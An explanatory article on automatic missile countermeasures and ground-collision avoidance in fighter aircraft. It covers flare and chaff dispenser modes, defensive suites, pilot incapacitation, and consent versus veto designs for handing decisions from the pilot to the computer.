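# Automatic missile evasion and countermeasures in fighter aircraft when the pilot does not respond

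## What happens when a missile is fired at a fighter, and why might the pilot not respond?

Military aircraft carry equipment to detect approaching missiles and make them miss. On a fighter, the pilot has traditionally handled much of this defence by noticing the warning, judging the threat, releasing decoys and turning hard at the right moment. Automatic missile defence hands some or all of those steps to a computer. Engineers have pursued it because an attack can be over in seconds, and because the pilot may be unconscious, disoriented or too busy. Whether a computer should step in depends a good deal on why the pilot hasn't responded, which is often hard for the aircraft's electronics to determine.

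### Missiles, and how a crew learns of them

Nearly all missiles fired at aircraft steer by radar or by heat. A radar-guided missile follows radio energy reflected off the target, from a transmitter that may be on the ground or in the missile's nose. A heat-seeking missile transmits nothing and uses an infrared sensor to follow heat from the engine exhaust and from metal warmed by friction with the air. *Decision Support System for Fighter Pilots* (Randleff, 2007), a Danish doctoral thesis, notes that many regard heat-seekers as the greatest threat to aircraft because the shoulder-launched kind is cheap, needs little training and fits in the boot of a car. Vehicle-mounted versions have a longer range. According to NDTV's *Explained*, Iran's Majid system tracks aircraft up to 15 km away without emitting radar, and fires a 75 kg missile at targets between 700 m and 8 km away at about twice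 the speed of sound. A miss by a few metres may not save the aircraft, because many missiles have a proximity fuse that detonates the warhead near the target.

A target aircraft can detect radar guidance. Its radar warning receiver compares incoming pulses with a library of known radars, then shows the crew a symbol for the radar's type and direction and sounds a tone. The receiver can distinguish a radar that is searching the sky from one that is tracking the aircraft. The display can become cluttered over hostile territory, where many radars may be in view but few or none are about to guide a missile.

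A radar warning receiver can't detect a heat-seeking missile, so the aircraft needs a missile warning system, whose sensors detect a missile's launch or approach and alert the crew or the defensive computer. One type compares successive infrared images to find a hot spot that grows quickly and keeps following the aircraft. Another detects ultraviolet light from the missile's exhaust plume, which changes during flight in ways that can indicate how long ago the missile was launched. A third type uses a small radar to measure the missile's distance and speed and estimate the time left before impact, but Randleff points out that some missiles can home on the radar's transmissions.

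Missiles are even harder to detect at long range. Scukins, Klein and colleagues (2024) assume in *BVR Gym*, a simulator for air combat beyond visual range, that a pilot may detect the flash of a launch but usually cannot track the missile afterwards, because it is so much smaller than the aircraft. A pilot who sees the flash therefore knows where the missile was launched but has to guess its current position.

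### Making the missile miss

Most countermeasures are "soft kill", meaning they deceive or blind the missile's guidance. Flares burn hot for a few seconds and give a heat-seeking missile a brighter target than the engine. Unlike the aircraft, they slow down sharply after release, and some seekers use that difference to reject them. Chaff, which also lasts only seconds, is a cloud of small reflective strips whose radar echo resembles the aircraft's. A radar jammer either drowns the true echo in noise or sends back false echoes that make the enemy radar compute the wrong range, speed or direction. An infrared jammer aims pulses of infrared energy at a heat-seeking missile's sensor.

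Some missiles steer towards a strong jamming signal, so jamming can draw them to the aircraft. A towed decoy deals with this by putting the jammer on a cable at a safe distance behind the aircraft. The fighter manoeuvres less freely while towing a decoy, and it usually carries no more than three.

The pilot can also maneuver to evade the missile, usually while using other countermeasures. A turn can hide the hot parts of the engine or show the enemy radar the side of the aircraft that returns the smallest echo. If the crew releases chaff at the same moment, the radar may transfer its lock to the chaff cloud. At close range, a hard turn can be too sharp for the missile's guidance and fins to follow. The remaining option is hard kill, in which the fighter launches an interceptor to destroy or damage the incoming missile.

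Timing matters for nearly all of these countermeasures. Chaff disperses before the missile arrives if it is released too early, and fails to divert the missile if it is released too late. A jammer may need a few seconds to take effect, and a towed decoy needs time to unreel. Flares are simpler to time because heat-seeking missiles tend to arrive sooner after launch, so aircraft usually release them as soon as the missile is detected.

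### How much time there is

To estimate the time to impact, suppose the aircraft flies at a constant 300 m/s and the missile flies at a constant speed along the same line. If they meet head-on, the time is the detection distance divided by the sum of their speeds. If the missile chases from behind, it is the distance divided by the difference. The simulation study *Learning-Based Multi-Stage Strategy for a Fixed-Wing Aircraft to Evade a Missile* (Niu, Zhou and Xiong, 2025) used missiles flying at 800 to 1,400 m/s that the aircraft first detects at 5 to 15 km. The ends of those ranges give the following times.

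| Missile speed | Distance at detection | Head-on | Chasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 m/s | 5 km | 2.9 s | 4.5 s |
| 1,400 m/s | 15 km | 8.8 s | 13.6 s |
| 800 m/s | 5 km | 4.5 s | 10 s |
| 800 m/s | 15 km | 13.6 s | 30 s |

The time to impact ranges from about 2.9 seconds (5,000 m at 1,700 m/s) to 30 seconds (15,000 m at 500 m/s). Shoulder-launched missiles fall near the short end, whatever their speed, because their operators usually fire from within a few kilometres. Randleff allows for as little as 2 to 3 seconds from launch to impact.

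A real missile's speed changes during flight. The missile modelled by Scukins and colleagues accelerates to about four times the speed of sound, climbs into thinner air to extend its range, and eventually runs out of fuel and slows down. A missile in a long tail chase may never reach its target, so the 30-second figure is the least reliable in the table. A pilot who turns away also moves from the head-on column towards the chasing one. In a level turn at 9 g (nine times the normal pull of gravity) and 300 m/s, the aircraft's heading changes by about 17 degrees a second, so a complete reversal takes more than ten seconds.

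The times in the table are also measured from detection and don't account for the delay before the pilot knows about the missile. Randleff estimates that a warning may take 0.1 to 0.5 seconds to cross the aircraft's data network. The delay is longer if the software waits to see whether a warning persists, to filter out reflections. Randleff allows a defensive computer about 0.2 seconds to produce a suggestion, so that the pilot keeps as much of the remaining time as possible.

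In laboratory tests, people press a button roughly a fifth to a quarter of a second after a light or tone appears. They take longer when they must choose between responses, and the delay grows with the number of options. A pilot who is expecting an attack and only has to press a dispense button could do so well within 2.9 seconds. But Niu and colleagues describe a harder task, in which the pilot has to interpret the warning, find the missile by eye and then select a manoeuvre, all in the same few seconds. The laboratory times are a minimum, measured in alert people with nothing else to do. A pilot with 30 seconds has time for judgement, but even a perfectly healthy pilot with three seconds has time for little more than a drilled reaction.

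### Why the pilot may do nothing

Loss of consciousness is the clearest case. In a hard turn, acceleration drives blood towards the pilot's legs and abdomen. Less blood returns to the heart, so the heart pumps less out and blood pressure at the level of the brain falls. If the body cannot compensate, the brain runs short of oxygen and the pilot passes out. Aviation doctors call this G-induced loss of consciousness, or G-LOC. Vision often dims or loses colour first, then may fail completely while the pilot is still awake. *From G tolerance to physiological state monitoring*, a review by Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), also describes near-loss of consciousness, in which the pilot is nominally conscious but attends poorly and reacts late.

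Pilots wear an inflating suit, tense their muscles and control their breathing to keep blood in the head under high acceleration. When they pass out, they stop straining, which leaves them exposed to an acceleration far above what a relaxed body tolerates.

The best figures on how long a pilot stays unconscious come from centrifuges. In *The +Gz recovery of consciousness curve*, Whinnery, Forster and Rogers (2014) analysed 760 episodes in healthy people, recorded between 1978 and 1992, with at least two investigators timing each one from video. Unconsciousness lasted 10.4 seconds on average and ranged from 1 to 38 seconds. It was shorter when the acceleration fell faster, averaging about 8.3 seconds when it fell by at least 1 g per second and 13.6 seconds when it fell by less than 0.5 g per second. Centrifuge operators ended each run as soon as they noticed that the subject had passed out.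 In flight nobody does this, and how fast the acceleration falls depends on what the aircraft does when the pilot's grip slackens.

Those times exclude the confusion that follows, when the pilot is awake but not yet fit to fly. *Cognitive Framework for Aircraft Piloting*, a review of research on pilots' mental performance, reports that within a minute of recovery people were still significantly worse at calculation and at tracking a moving target. Tracking is close to what a pilot must do to fly an evasive turn.

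*The +Gz-induced loss of consciousness curve* (Whinnery and Forster, 2013) reports that a rapid rise to more than 5 g took 9.7 seconds on average to cause loss of consciousness. A pilot who begins a hard turn three seconds before impact will therefore probably still be awake when the missile arrives. If g-induced loss of consciousness (G-LOC) is why the pilot doesn't respond in so short an attack, it most likely began earlier, in a dogfight or while dodging a previous missile. In a 30-second chase, the pilot could pass out during the evasion and come round after about 20 seconds, dazed, with the missile still behind. Times vary widely around these averages, and an older curve cited in the paper puts the onset at only 2 to 5 seconds, so this is only a rough guide to which attacks are dangerous in this way.

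G-LOC is also not rare over a career. Wang and colleagues collected surveys in which 14.8% of 809 British fighter aircrew, 9% of 65 Australian fighter pilots and 8.2% of 594 Chinese aircrew reported having experienced it. In the British survey, 32.2% reported near-loss of consciousness. These are lifetime histories from aircrew who survived to be surveyed, and they don't give a rate per flight, let alone per missile attack.

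A conscious pilot may fail to respond because of spatial disorientation. In cloud or darkness, or after a violent manoeuvre, the inner ear can give a convincing but false sense of which way is up. The pilot may then freeze, or may be busy recovering the aircraft when the missile warning sounds. In the NATO study *Human Consequences of Agile Aircraft*, Lyons, Albery and colleagues (2001) expected this risk and that of G-LOC to grow as fighters became more agile. They also noted that a pilot who sits passively while the aircraft evades a missile automatically can become more disoriented, and airsick as well. Automatic evasion might therefore save the pilot from a missile but leave them less able to fly the aircraft afterwards.

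Overload is a more common reason for a pilot not to respond. In combat a fighter pilot flies at high speed while monitoring several displays, listening to warning tones and talking by radio with other aircraft and people on the ground. When a missile warning sounds, the pilot may be busy with something equally urgent, or may not notice the warning among the other sounds. The two cases look the same from outside but need different remedies, because a louder or clearer alert helps a pilot who missed the first one but makes things worse for a pilot who is already overloaded.

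A pilot may not respond because the aircraft gives no warning. An American F-15E that Iran shot down in 2026 had no sensors for detecting heat-seeking missiles, according to TWZ's *Did sensors on Iranian drones help shoot down F-15E*. Its weapon systems officer later likened the impact to a "freight train", Slayton (2026) reports in *Air Force colonel recounts 'Dude 44' rescue*. The newer F-15EX has mounting points for a missile warning system but entered service without one. In September 2026 the US Air Force asked industry what it could supply quickly, but D'Urso (2026), in *U.S. Air Force Looks To Finally Add Missile Warning System To F-15EX*, notes that the request was market research and carried no commitment to buy. An automatic system in such an aircraft couldn't respond to a heat-seeking missile either, because nothing would trigger it.

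Injury can also prevent a pilot from responding. A proximity-fused warhead may wound the crew but leave the aircraft flying as a second missile approaches.

Finally, the pilot may have considered acting and decided against it. In December 2024 the American cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two US Navy F/A-18s for enemies as they returned to their carrier, and fired on both. The first crew ejected, about three seconds before impact according to an unnamed source quoted by Fox News. The second crew lit the afterburners and manoeuvred, but the missile kept following. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, the pilot had one hand on the ejection handle when he told his colleague to "Give it one more second". Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), drawing on the Navy's investigation, reports that the two men had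 been watching the missile's rocket motor and saw it fade and burn out. The missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them, and they landed safely.

That crew held off ejecting but still defended themselves, so they were not completely inactive. They were conscious and used the last seconds to gather information before an irreversible step. A device that treated their hesitation as incapacity and fired the seats would have lost a sound aircraft and put two people in the sea at night.

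A pilot may also save flares because the aircraft carries few and the flight home crosses more hostile ground. The pilot may leave the jammer off because switching it on can alert a radar operator who had not noticed the aircraft. Or the pilot may recognise the alarm as false, since a brief reflection can trigger a missile warning. In each case, the control inputs are the same as if the pilot were unconscious, so a system that relies on the lack of input alone will sometimes overrule a pilot who was right not to respond.

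Sensors on the pilot's body might eventually help show whether a pilot who does not respond is unconscious. Wang and colleagues discuss brain waves, heart signals and brain oxygen levels as possible early signs of G-LOC, but they say their framework needs further testing in centrifuges and in flight before anyone bases operational decisions on it. Even a perfect detector of unconsciousness could not establish whether a conscious pilot has missed the warning or has chosen to wait.

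### Asking the pilot, or not asking

Designers therefore have to decide in advance how the system will treat a pilot's silence. In consent mode, the system proposes an action and waits for approval, so silence counts as refusal. In veto mode, it announces an action and carries it out unless the pilot stops it in time, which makes silence a form of approval. With advance consent, the pilot switches on an automatic mode beforehand and is not asked about each action, so silence during the attack doesn't affect what the system does. Randleff describes an electronic warfare system from Terma, a Danish defence company, that offered two of these options. In its semi-automatic mode, the computer selects a combination of countermeasures and the pilot approves it with a switch. In automatic mode, the computer starts the selected programme without that approval. Veto mode needs a delay long enough for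 a person to object. A 30-second chase easily allows for this, but in a three-second attack such a delay would use up the time the defence needs.

The choice also depends on what the machine would do, because some automatic responses are much more mature than others. Automatic release of flares and chaff is established practice, and a missile warning can trigger the dispensers directly. Automatic jamming is also in service. The F-15's newer self-protection suite, EPAWSS, can respond to a hostile radar or missile with jamming or expendable decoys, according to the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E. Automatic manoeuvring is less mature. Some fighters already have systems that take over the controls to avoid hitting the ground, but computer-flown missile evasion is still limited to simulation and experimental flying. Shooting down the incoming missile from a fighter is even further off,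 with systems still at the proposal or development stage.

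## Which countermeasures already work without the pilot?

The American AN/ALE-47 dispenser is a good example of automatic flare and chaff release because its makers and the US military have published a fair amount about it. BAE Systems' *ALE-47 Airborne Countermeasures Dispenser System* reports more than 4,000 installed, on 37 types of aircraft in 30 countries. Fighters such as the F-16 and F/A-18 carry it, but the clearest public account of how it works is in *TM 1-1520-240-10*, the operator's manual for a US Army helicopter, the CH-47 Chinook.

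### From warning to release

Once a Chinook helicopter's missile warning system detects a heat-seeking missile, the aircraft can release flares without the crew touching anything. The warning system, a small radar, alerts the dispenser's central computer, called the programmer. The programmer chooses what to release and sends fire commands to two sequencers, one for each side of the fuselage. Each sequencer finds a dispenser holding the right cartridge and fires the flare with an electrical pulse. The pulse lasts 20 milliseconds, according to a second Chinook manual, *TM 55-1520-240-23-10*. The sequencer also counts the remaining cartridges, checks for misfires and reports both to the programmer.

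On a fighter, the alert may come from the radar warning receiver, which also identifies the threat. Randleff explains that the receiver's table of known radars can include the missile usually paired with each one. The dispenser can then match its response to that missile. *AN/ALE-47 CMDS*, a brochure from Symetrics Industries, the US government's prime contractor for the system, describes a response by the type and number of decoys, the sequence and pattern of release, and the timing.

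Chaff is harder to time than flares, and its effect depends on how the aircraft manoeuvres after releasing it. A tracking radar follows its target only within a limited band of distance called the range gate. According to Randleff, the chaff and the aircraft at first return a combined echo, and its centre shifts backwards towards the cloud. If the aircraft leaves the range gate before the cloud disperses, the radar has to search for it again. An automatic dispenser can release chaff at the right moment while the pilot is unconscious, but the chaff is less likely to work without an evasive turn.

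### The mission data file

People decide before take-off how the programmer will respond. Its software consists of an operational flight program, which handles communications and calculations, and a mission data file. The file contains the settings for a particular aircraft and mission, including which decoys are on board and how many to release in what order. The Department of the Air Force's *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (2021) makes the same division for American electronic warfare equipment in general. Under its definitions, mission data enable a processor to recognise signals, warn of threats and trigger jamming or decoys, while the flight program contains no information about specific threats. Operational commands can change the mission data but not the flight program.

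Keeping the file current is largely intelligence work. Analysts gather the characteristics of enemy, friendly and civilian radars so that the equipment doesn't mistake one for another. When a threat changes, a reprogramming centre tests the effect on each defensive system and decides what to do. Routine updates come out about every 18 months. Urgent ones should reach the field within 72 hours, and staff work on emergency changes around the clock until they finish.

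Technicians then have to load the new file into the aircraft. At Kunsan Air Base in South Korea, the 8th Fighter Wing's *Electronic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming (EWIR)* (2013) bars them from loading anything until the operations group commander approves it. After that, the wing aims to finish the first aircraft within two hours of notifying maintenance staff. The Air Force has been trying to shorten the whole process. Aronson's *Breathing AIR into MDF reprogramming* describes trials in which specialists estimated the risk in a file so that commanders could weigh a fuller technical review against a faster release.

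Automatic release therefore carries out a decision that people made days or months earlier. This lets specialists compare responses and test them in a laboratory, which a pilot with three seconds cannot do. But according to Air Combat Command's *36th EWS IRCM Software*, the squadron that checks these files long could not simulate the F-16's data traffic to the ALE-47. Once it acquired software to do so, it could test the semi-automatic and automatic functions in new ways.

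A file written in advance can also be out of date. Air Force rules allow a reprogramming centre to respond to a changed threat by recommending new tactics instead of changing the software. New tactics may be a sensible response for an alert crew, but a pilot who has passed out can't carry them out.

Engineers hope to close this gap with "cognitive" electronic warfare, in which software on the aircraft would analyse an unfamiliar signal and devise a countermeasure on the spot. In Breaking Defense (2023), Joshua Koslov, then commander of the US Air Force's Spectrum Warfare Wing, called self-reprogramming equipment "pretty far away". AI has advanced a great deal in the three years since, but no public description of the ALE-47 includes such a capability.

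### The four modes

The ALE-47 has four operating modes. All four rows of this table are based on the Symetrics brochure, and the bypass row also uses the Chinook operator's manual.

| Mode | Who detects the threat? | Who chooses the response? | Who consents to release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Crew | Crew, from stored programmes | Crew |
| Semi-automatic | Dispenser, using sensor data | Dispenser | Crew, for each release |
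| Automatic | Dispenser, using sensor data | Dispenser | Crew, in advance, by selecting the mode |
| Bypass | Crew | Crew, without stored programmes | Crew |

According to the brochure, the dispenser "consents to release" in automatic mode, though in practice the crew has consented in advance by turning the switch. BAE Systems states that the automatic response "maximizes protection", which is plausible given how little time there may be, but the company gives no figures to support it.

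Bypass mode is a backup that lets the crew fire decoys by hand if the programmer fails. On the Chinook, either pilot can do so with a switch on the control stick. An incapacitated pilot cannot use this mode, so a programmer failure would leave that pilot with no automatic release.

Sources differ on what semi-automatic mode does. In the brochure, it requires the crew's consent before releasing decoys. The Chinook operator's manual, *TM 1-1520-240-10*, defines semi-automatic and automatic in identical words, with both releasing decoys "without operator action" once the warning system detects a threat. The second Chinook manual also has the dispenser firing automatically in both modes. A Chinook set to semi-automatic should therefore defend an unconscious crew, but an aircraft wired as in the brochure would not release decoys without approval. Neither manual explains the difference. The ALE-47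 is highly configurable, and the Army may have had no use for a separate consent mode on this helicopter.

There is less public detail about fighters. *CMS*, a guide to the countermeasures switch in an F-16 flight simulator, makes the same division as the brochure. In semi-automatic mode, the pilot presses the switch for each threat. In automatic mode, one press gives consent, and the dispenser then responds to each threat that the radar warning receiver detects. If the pilot switches to manual mode and back, the consent remains in effect and automatic release resumes at the next threat. A simulator guide is weak evidence about the real aircraft, but it shows how advance consent could work in a fighter.

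The guide also shows that automatic mode is not enough on its own, because the dispenser can respond only to the sensors connected to it. An F-16 that relied on its radar warning receiver alone would release nothing against a heat-seeking missile, even in automatic mode. On the Chinook, by contrast, the missile warning system triggers the flares, and the dispenser's radar warning input is not in use. Older fighters can gain missile-warning sensors without major structural work. Randleff describes an underwing pylon for the F-16 that holds infrared sensors of this kind and extra chaff or flares.

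### Jamming and complete defensive suites

Newer fighters link their warning sensors, jammers and dispensers through a central computer. The Eurofighter Typhoon's system is called Praetorian. Its missile warning radar has two antennas facing forward and one facing aft. According to *Praetorian Today*, a page by the system's manufacturer, the EuroDASS consortium, this radar can follow a missile even after its motor burns out and can "automatically activate the chaff/flare dispensers".

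Typhoon's automation extends to jamming. Scott (2023), in *Keeping Praetorian on Guard*, describes a defensive aids computer with a "fully automated capability" to analyse and respond to several threats. It ranks the threats, coordinates the countermeasures and authorises particular jamming techniques. Coordination matters because countermeasures can interfere with or reinforce one another. For example, EuroDASS notes that a chaff cloud can make the towed decoy a more attractive target.

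The Typhoon carries two of these decoys, each on a 100-metre cable. EuroDASS rates them for speeds up to Mach 2 and turns up to 9 g, so towing one may restrict the Typhoon less than Randleff's general account of towed decoys suggests. Neither Scott nor EuroDASS makes clear whether the computer can deploy a decoy on its own.

It is also unclear how much Typhoon pilots leave to the computer in combat. Leonardo's *Enhancing the Typhoon's Praetorian guard* (2026) describes both coordinated responses to several threats at once and clear displays that help the pilot decide quickly, but it does not specify when the pilot has to approve a response. The documents show that the Typhoon can release decoys and manage jamming automatically, but not which settings its squadrons use.

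The makers have been more cautious about machine learning, which Scott reports they were exploring as a way to recognise and jam unfamiliar signals. Phil Liddiard, a Leonardo executive, told him that such software would change too quickly for a full safety clearance each time. Liddiard proposed keeping it from degrading the basic system and offering its output to the pilot as "additional advice". Under this plan, the functions best suited to an unfamiliar missile would still need a conscious pilot to act on that advice.

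France's Rafale has a comparable suite, SPECTRA, which two of the companies behind the aircraft describe differently. Thales writes that SPECTRA enables "the pilot and the system" to respond with jamming, decoys, manoeuvres or a combination. Dassault Aviation's *Detect and pursue* describes the pilot as reacting. Both could be accurate if SPECTRA has several modes or automates only some responses, but they are too brief to show whether a Rafale would release flares while its pilot was unconscious.

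Saab makes a broader claim for Arexis, the equipment family that includes the Gripen E's suite. Defence Industry Europe's *Saab's Arexis* reports that Arexis's AI components analyse signals, identify threats and deploy countermeasures "as required", to reduce the pilot's workload. Saab's *Gripen's MFS-EW system is made for tomorrow* claims less, describing the Gripen E suite as a warner that cues countermeasures and jammers. A cue might trigger a jammer directly or only prompt the pilot to use it, so this wording also leaves open whether the suite can act without the pilot.

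More is publicly known about how the F-35's mission data is prepared than about how the aircraft responds in flight. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35*, an American squadron leads the laboratory that supplies mission data files to all the US services, and Australian and British squadrons at the same Florida base prepare files for their own forces. Typhoon and Rafale operators can also write their own threat data. Two air forces flying the same fighter may therefore get different automatic responses to the same missile.

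### Levels of automation

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale for how much of a decision a computer takes over. At level 1 the human does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options, narrowed to a single suggestion by level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to object before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then informs the human. At higher levels it tells the human less and less, and at level 10 it ignores the human altogether.

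Manual release is close to level 1, although the sensors may still warn the crew. Semi-automatic release, as the brochure describes it, is level 5. Automatic release is about level 7, if the cockpit shows what the dispenser has released, and so is the Chinook's version of semi-automatic release. Liddiard's advisory software for the Typhoon would be around level 4.

None of the published ALE-47 modes is at level 6, the veto mode. According to the F-16 simulator guide, the pilot consents to automatic release in advance and can then cancel it, but the dispenser doesn't pause for an objection before it fires. This makes sense for flares, since a short attack leaves no time for an objection and an unnecessary release usually wastes only a few cartridges.

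The scale understates the pilot's control here because it rates a single decision and leaves out consent given earlier. Automatic release is level 7 when a missile arrives, but the pilot chose that mode beforehand, for example before entering hostile airspace, and can usually cancel it.

### Experiments on consent and veto

Consent mode keeps a human in charge only if the human can judge the proposal in time. The psychologists Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter tested this in *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (2001). Thirty airline pilots who flew the Boeing 757 completed eight simulated descents while air traffic control sent them instructions. In each descent, either the instruction had incompatible goals or the aircraft's automation was about to carry it out wrongly. The pilots had to notice the problem and withhold their approval.

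They often failed to notice, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead. They did worst when the automation carried out an instruction wrongly, and were most likely to miss the problem when it did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter blamed poor feedback from the aircraft and the difficulty of predicting what the automation would do next. *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, Olson's 1999 doctoral dissertation, supervised by Sarter, reports the same pattern, but it appears to describe the same research and so adds little independent support.

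The result weakens the case for asking a fighter pilot to approve each release, since a hurried approval may involve little judgement. But the comparison is limited, because approving flares is simpler than checking a change to a descent. The airline pilots also made the mistake of allowing something they should have stopped, and the experiment did not measure how often a pilot who has passed out fails to approve something useful.

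Veto mode has its own difficulty, which is deciding when to step in. Dekker and Woods studied this problem in air traffic control in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*. They taught controllers, pilots and airline dispatchers the rules of a proposed system in which aircraft would choose their own paths and controllers would step in only when necessary, then had them work through possible future incidents. If they stepped in early, they had little evidence that they needed to, but if they waited for clearer evidence, they had little time left to fix the problem. A fighter pilot with a veto would have only seconds to make the same choice.

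In the survey *Automation management strategies*, 206 airline pilots strongly preferred consent mode over veto mode or full automation, mainly because they wanted to stay in control. They were more willing to accept veto mode when time was short, workload was high or the task was less critical. Evading a missile involves extreme time pressure and a heavy workload, but it is also about as critical as a task can be, so the survey results don't clearly support either mode. 78.2% of the pilots said that automation had surprised them, which may help explain why they preferred consent.

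These studies used different people and tasks, so they don't directly compare consent with veto, and none tested fighter pilots under missile attack. But they suggest that both modes work poorly when a person has only seconds to understand what the machine is doing. For flares and chaff, that favours letting the pilot choose the mode before the attack.

### Limited decoys and visible flares

Automatic release can still use up the aircraft's decoys. Each magazine on the Chinook holds up to 30 cartridges, so its four dispensers carry at most 120. If, for example, every warning triggered the release of eight flares, a full load would last for 15 warnings, including false alarms. A fighter with 60 flares would run out during the eighth warning.

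Randleff treated the use of decoys as an optimisation problem, because a decoy released now may be unavailable for a more dangerous missile later in the flight. His mathematical model could find the best allocation, but too slowly to be useful in an attack, so he turned to a faster method that looks for a good allocation without guaranteeing the best one. A stored programme is faster still, but it may not account for later threats on the route home.

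A pilot can reduce this waste by cancelling unnecessary releases. According to the F-16 simulator guide, automatic release continues until the threat disappears, the pilot cancels it or the decoys run out. If the pilot is unconscious and a faulty sensor keeps reporting a threat, the release will stop only when the decoys run out. A cap on the number of decoys per warning would save some for later, but it might cut short the response to a real missile.

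Flares can also reveal the aircraft's position. They are visible from many kilometres away at night, and some leave smoke by day. This hardly matters if a missile is already on its way, but a release triggered by a false alarm can alert people on the ground who had not noticed the aircraft.

Randleff notes that pilots sometimes accept that exposure and release flares before any launch, to keep a heat-seeking missile from locking on. A dispenser that waits for a missile warning cannot do this. A crew that would rather stay hidden can disconnect the warning system from the dispenser, and the Chinook has a switch for this. The crew then avoids accidental releases, but also gives up automatic protection if both pilots are later unable to act.

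## When does a fighter already take the controls from its pilot?

An unnecessary manoeuvre could injure the pilot or put the aircraft in the path of another, whereas an unnecessary flare just wastes a cartridge. The US Air Force has nevertheless let a computer take over the controls of its F-16s since 2014, but only when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. This system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), is the closest thing in service to a fighter that saves itself when its pilot does not respond.

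### Why warnings were not enough

Pilots sometimes fly undamaged fighters into the ground because they have passed out, lost track of which way is up or become absorbed in a target. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* cites Air Force statistics in which such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

Engineers tried warnings first. According to Air Force Magazine, the F-16 had received six different warning systems before Auto GCAS. Amy Burns, who managed the collision avoidance programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), told the magazine that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. Warnings could not help an unconscious pilot, and pilots who received them too early learned to ignore them or switched them off.

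Warnings did help some pilots. In the doctoral dissertation *Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)*, US Air Force colonel Suplisson (2015) reports that the Navy credited a newer warning system with six saves in its F/A-18s by October 2014. The Naval Safety Center also found a statistically significant fall in ground collisions. But these systems depended on a pilot who could hear the warning and fly the recovery.

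### How Auto GCAS works

Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain. The F-16's map comes from radar measurements that the Space Shuttle Endeavour made in February 2000, and gives the surface height at points about 90 metres apart. The radar often picked up treetops and buildings as well as bare ground, which is useful because the system is meant to avoid all of them. In flight, satellite navigation and inertial sensors fix the aircraft's position on the map. Unlike a terrain-following radar, they transmit nothing that an enemy could detect.

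The computer then predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began at that instant. Suplisson explains that it repeats this prediction 12 times a second. It also scans a fan-shaped area of the map ahead of the aircraft, divides it into bands by distance and keeps the highest point in each band. This produces a side view of the terrain, with height plotted against distance. The method is fast, and it is usually cautious because it treats a peak off to one side as if it lay straight ahead.

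The flight control computer starts the recovery when the predicted recovery path meets this profile, which includes a safety buffer. If the aircraft is banked at 90 degrees or less, it rolls towards wings-level and pulls up at the same time. If it is banked more steeply, it rolls first and starts to pull only once the bank angle drops below 90 degrees, because pulling while upside down would steepen the dive. The standard pull is 5 g, a limit based more on what the pilot's body can take than on what the airframe can. At low speeds, where the wings cannot produce 5 g, the system still offers protection with as little as 2 g.

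Two chevrons on the head-up display move together and form an X as the recovery begins, and a loud tone sounds. Once the aircraft is clear of the terrain, the computer returns control to the pilot. If the pilot were still unconscious and the aircraft began another dive, the same predictions should trigger another recovery. However, the system cannot fly home or land, so the pilot would eventually have to wake up and take over.

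### Why it waits

Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* lists the designers' three priorities for Auto GCAS in order. First, the system must do no harm, so it must not put the aircraft out of control or exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot. Second, it must not interfere with low flying, ground attack, combat manoeuvres or close formation. The third priority is to prevent collisions.

Suplisson explains this order by noting that pilots would turn off a system that sometimes made matters worse or kept interrupting them, so it would not prevent many collisions. The designers therefore accepted less protection to reduce nuisance activations, meaning interventions when the pilot had the situation under control.

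Test pilots flew F-16s towards the ground at Edwards Air Force Base, California, between January and October 1997 to find out how late the system had to act. They started each recovery themselves with a switch that commanded the same automatic roll and pull. They repeated each dive at progressively lower heights for as long as they felt comfortable, and rated their anxiety after each one. The results indicated that an alert pilot would not willingly start a recovery with less than 1.5 seconds of available reaction time, which is the time left before a recovery must begin if it is to succeed.

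Air Force Magazine reports that the team designed Auto GCAS to act later still, with between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds left.

| Available reaction time | What happens |
|---|---|
| More than 1.5 s | The pilot may be diving on purpose, and Auto GCAS leaves the controls alone |
| 1.5 to 0.8 s | An alert pilot should already be recovering, but Auto GCAS still waits |
| 0.8 to 0.25 s | Auto GCAS takes control |
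| 0 s | The standard recovery can no longer clear the ground |

The gap between 1.5 and 0.8 seconds lets an alert pilot finish a deliberate low pass without a struggle over the controls, but it leaves a thin margin. In a 50-degree dive at 650 knots, a fighter loses roughly 250 metres of height every second, so the trigger leaves a margin of about 60 to 200 metres. A person needs most of that time just to react to a tone. The 1.5-second figure is also specific to the F-16 and to pilots who knew what was coming. Suplisson notes that a tanker or bomber would need its own tests.

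Researchers have since turned the idea of a nuisance-free recovery into mathematics. Altunkaya and Özkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*, give two conditions. The recovery must be timely, so that the aircraft comes down exactly to the edge of the safety buffer and no further:

minimum over time of (aircraft height − terrain height) = buffer height

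The recovery must also be aggressive, with at least one control command at its allowed limit from the start of the manoeuvre until the aircraft is closest to the ground. If a recovery fails either test, the pilot could have waited longer and pulled harder, and may resent the interruption.

The paper's own design uses the aircraft's current state to work out which commands would keep it out of the buffer, without predicting a whole recovery path. It overrides the pilot only as far as necessary. In simulations of an F-16, it avoided the ground in 849 of 850 randomly chosen dives. That is promising for a method that needs less computing, though the fielded system has been tested by years of real flying.

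### Acting without a diagnosis

Auto GCAS needs no sensor on the pilot because its trigger depends only on where the aircraft is and where it is heading. It performs the same recovery at the same point whether the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or staring at a target. A competent pilot has almost no reason to keep diving once less than 1.5 seconds remain, so the failure to pull up is enough evidence that something is wrong, and the computer does not need to identify the cause.

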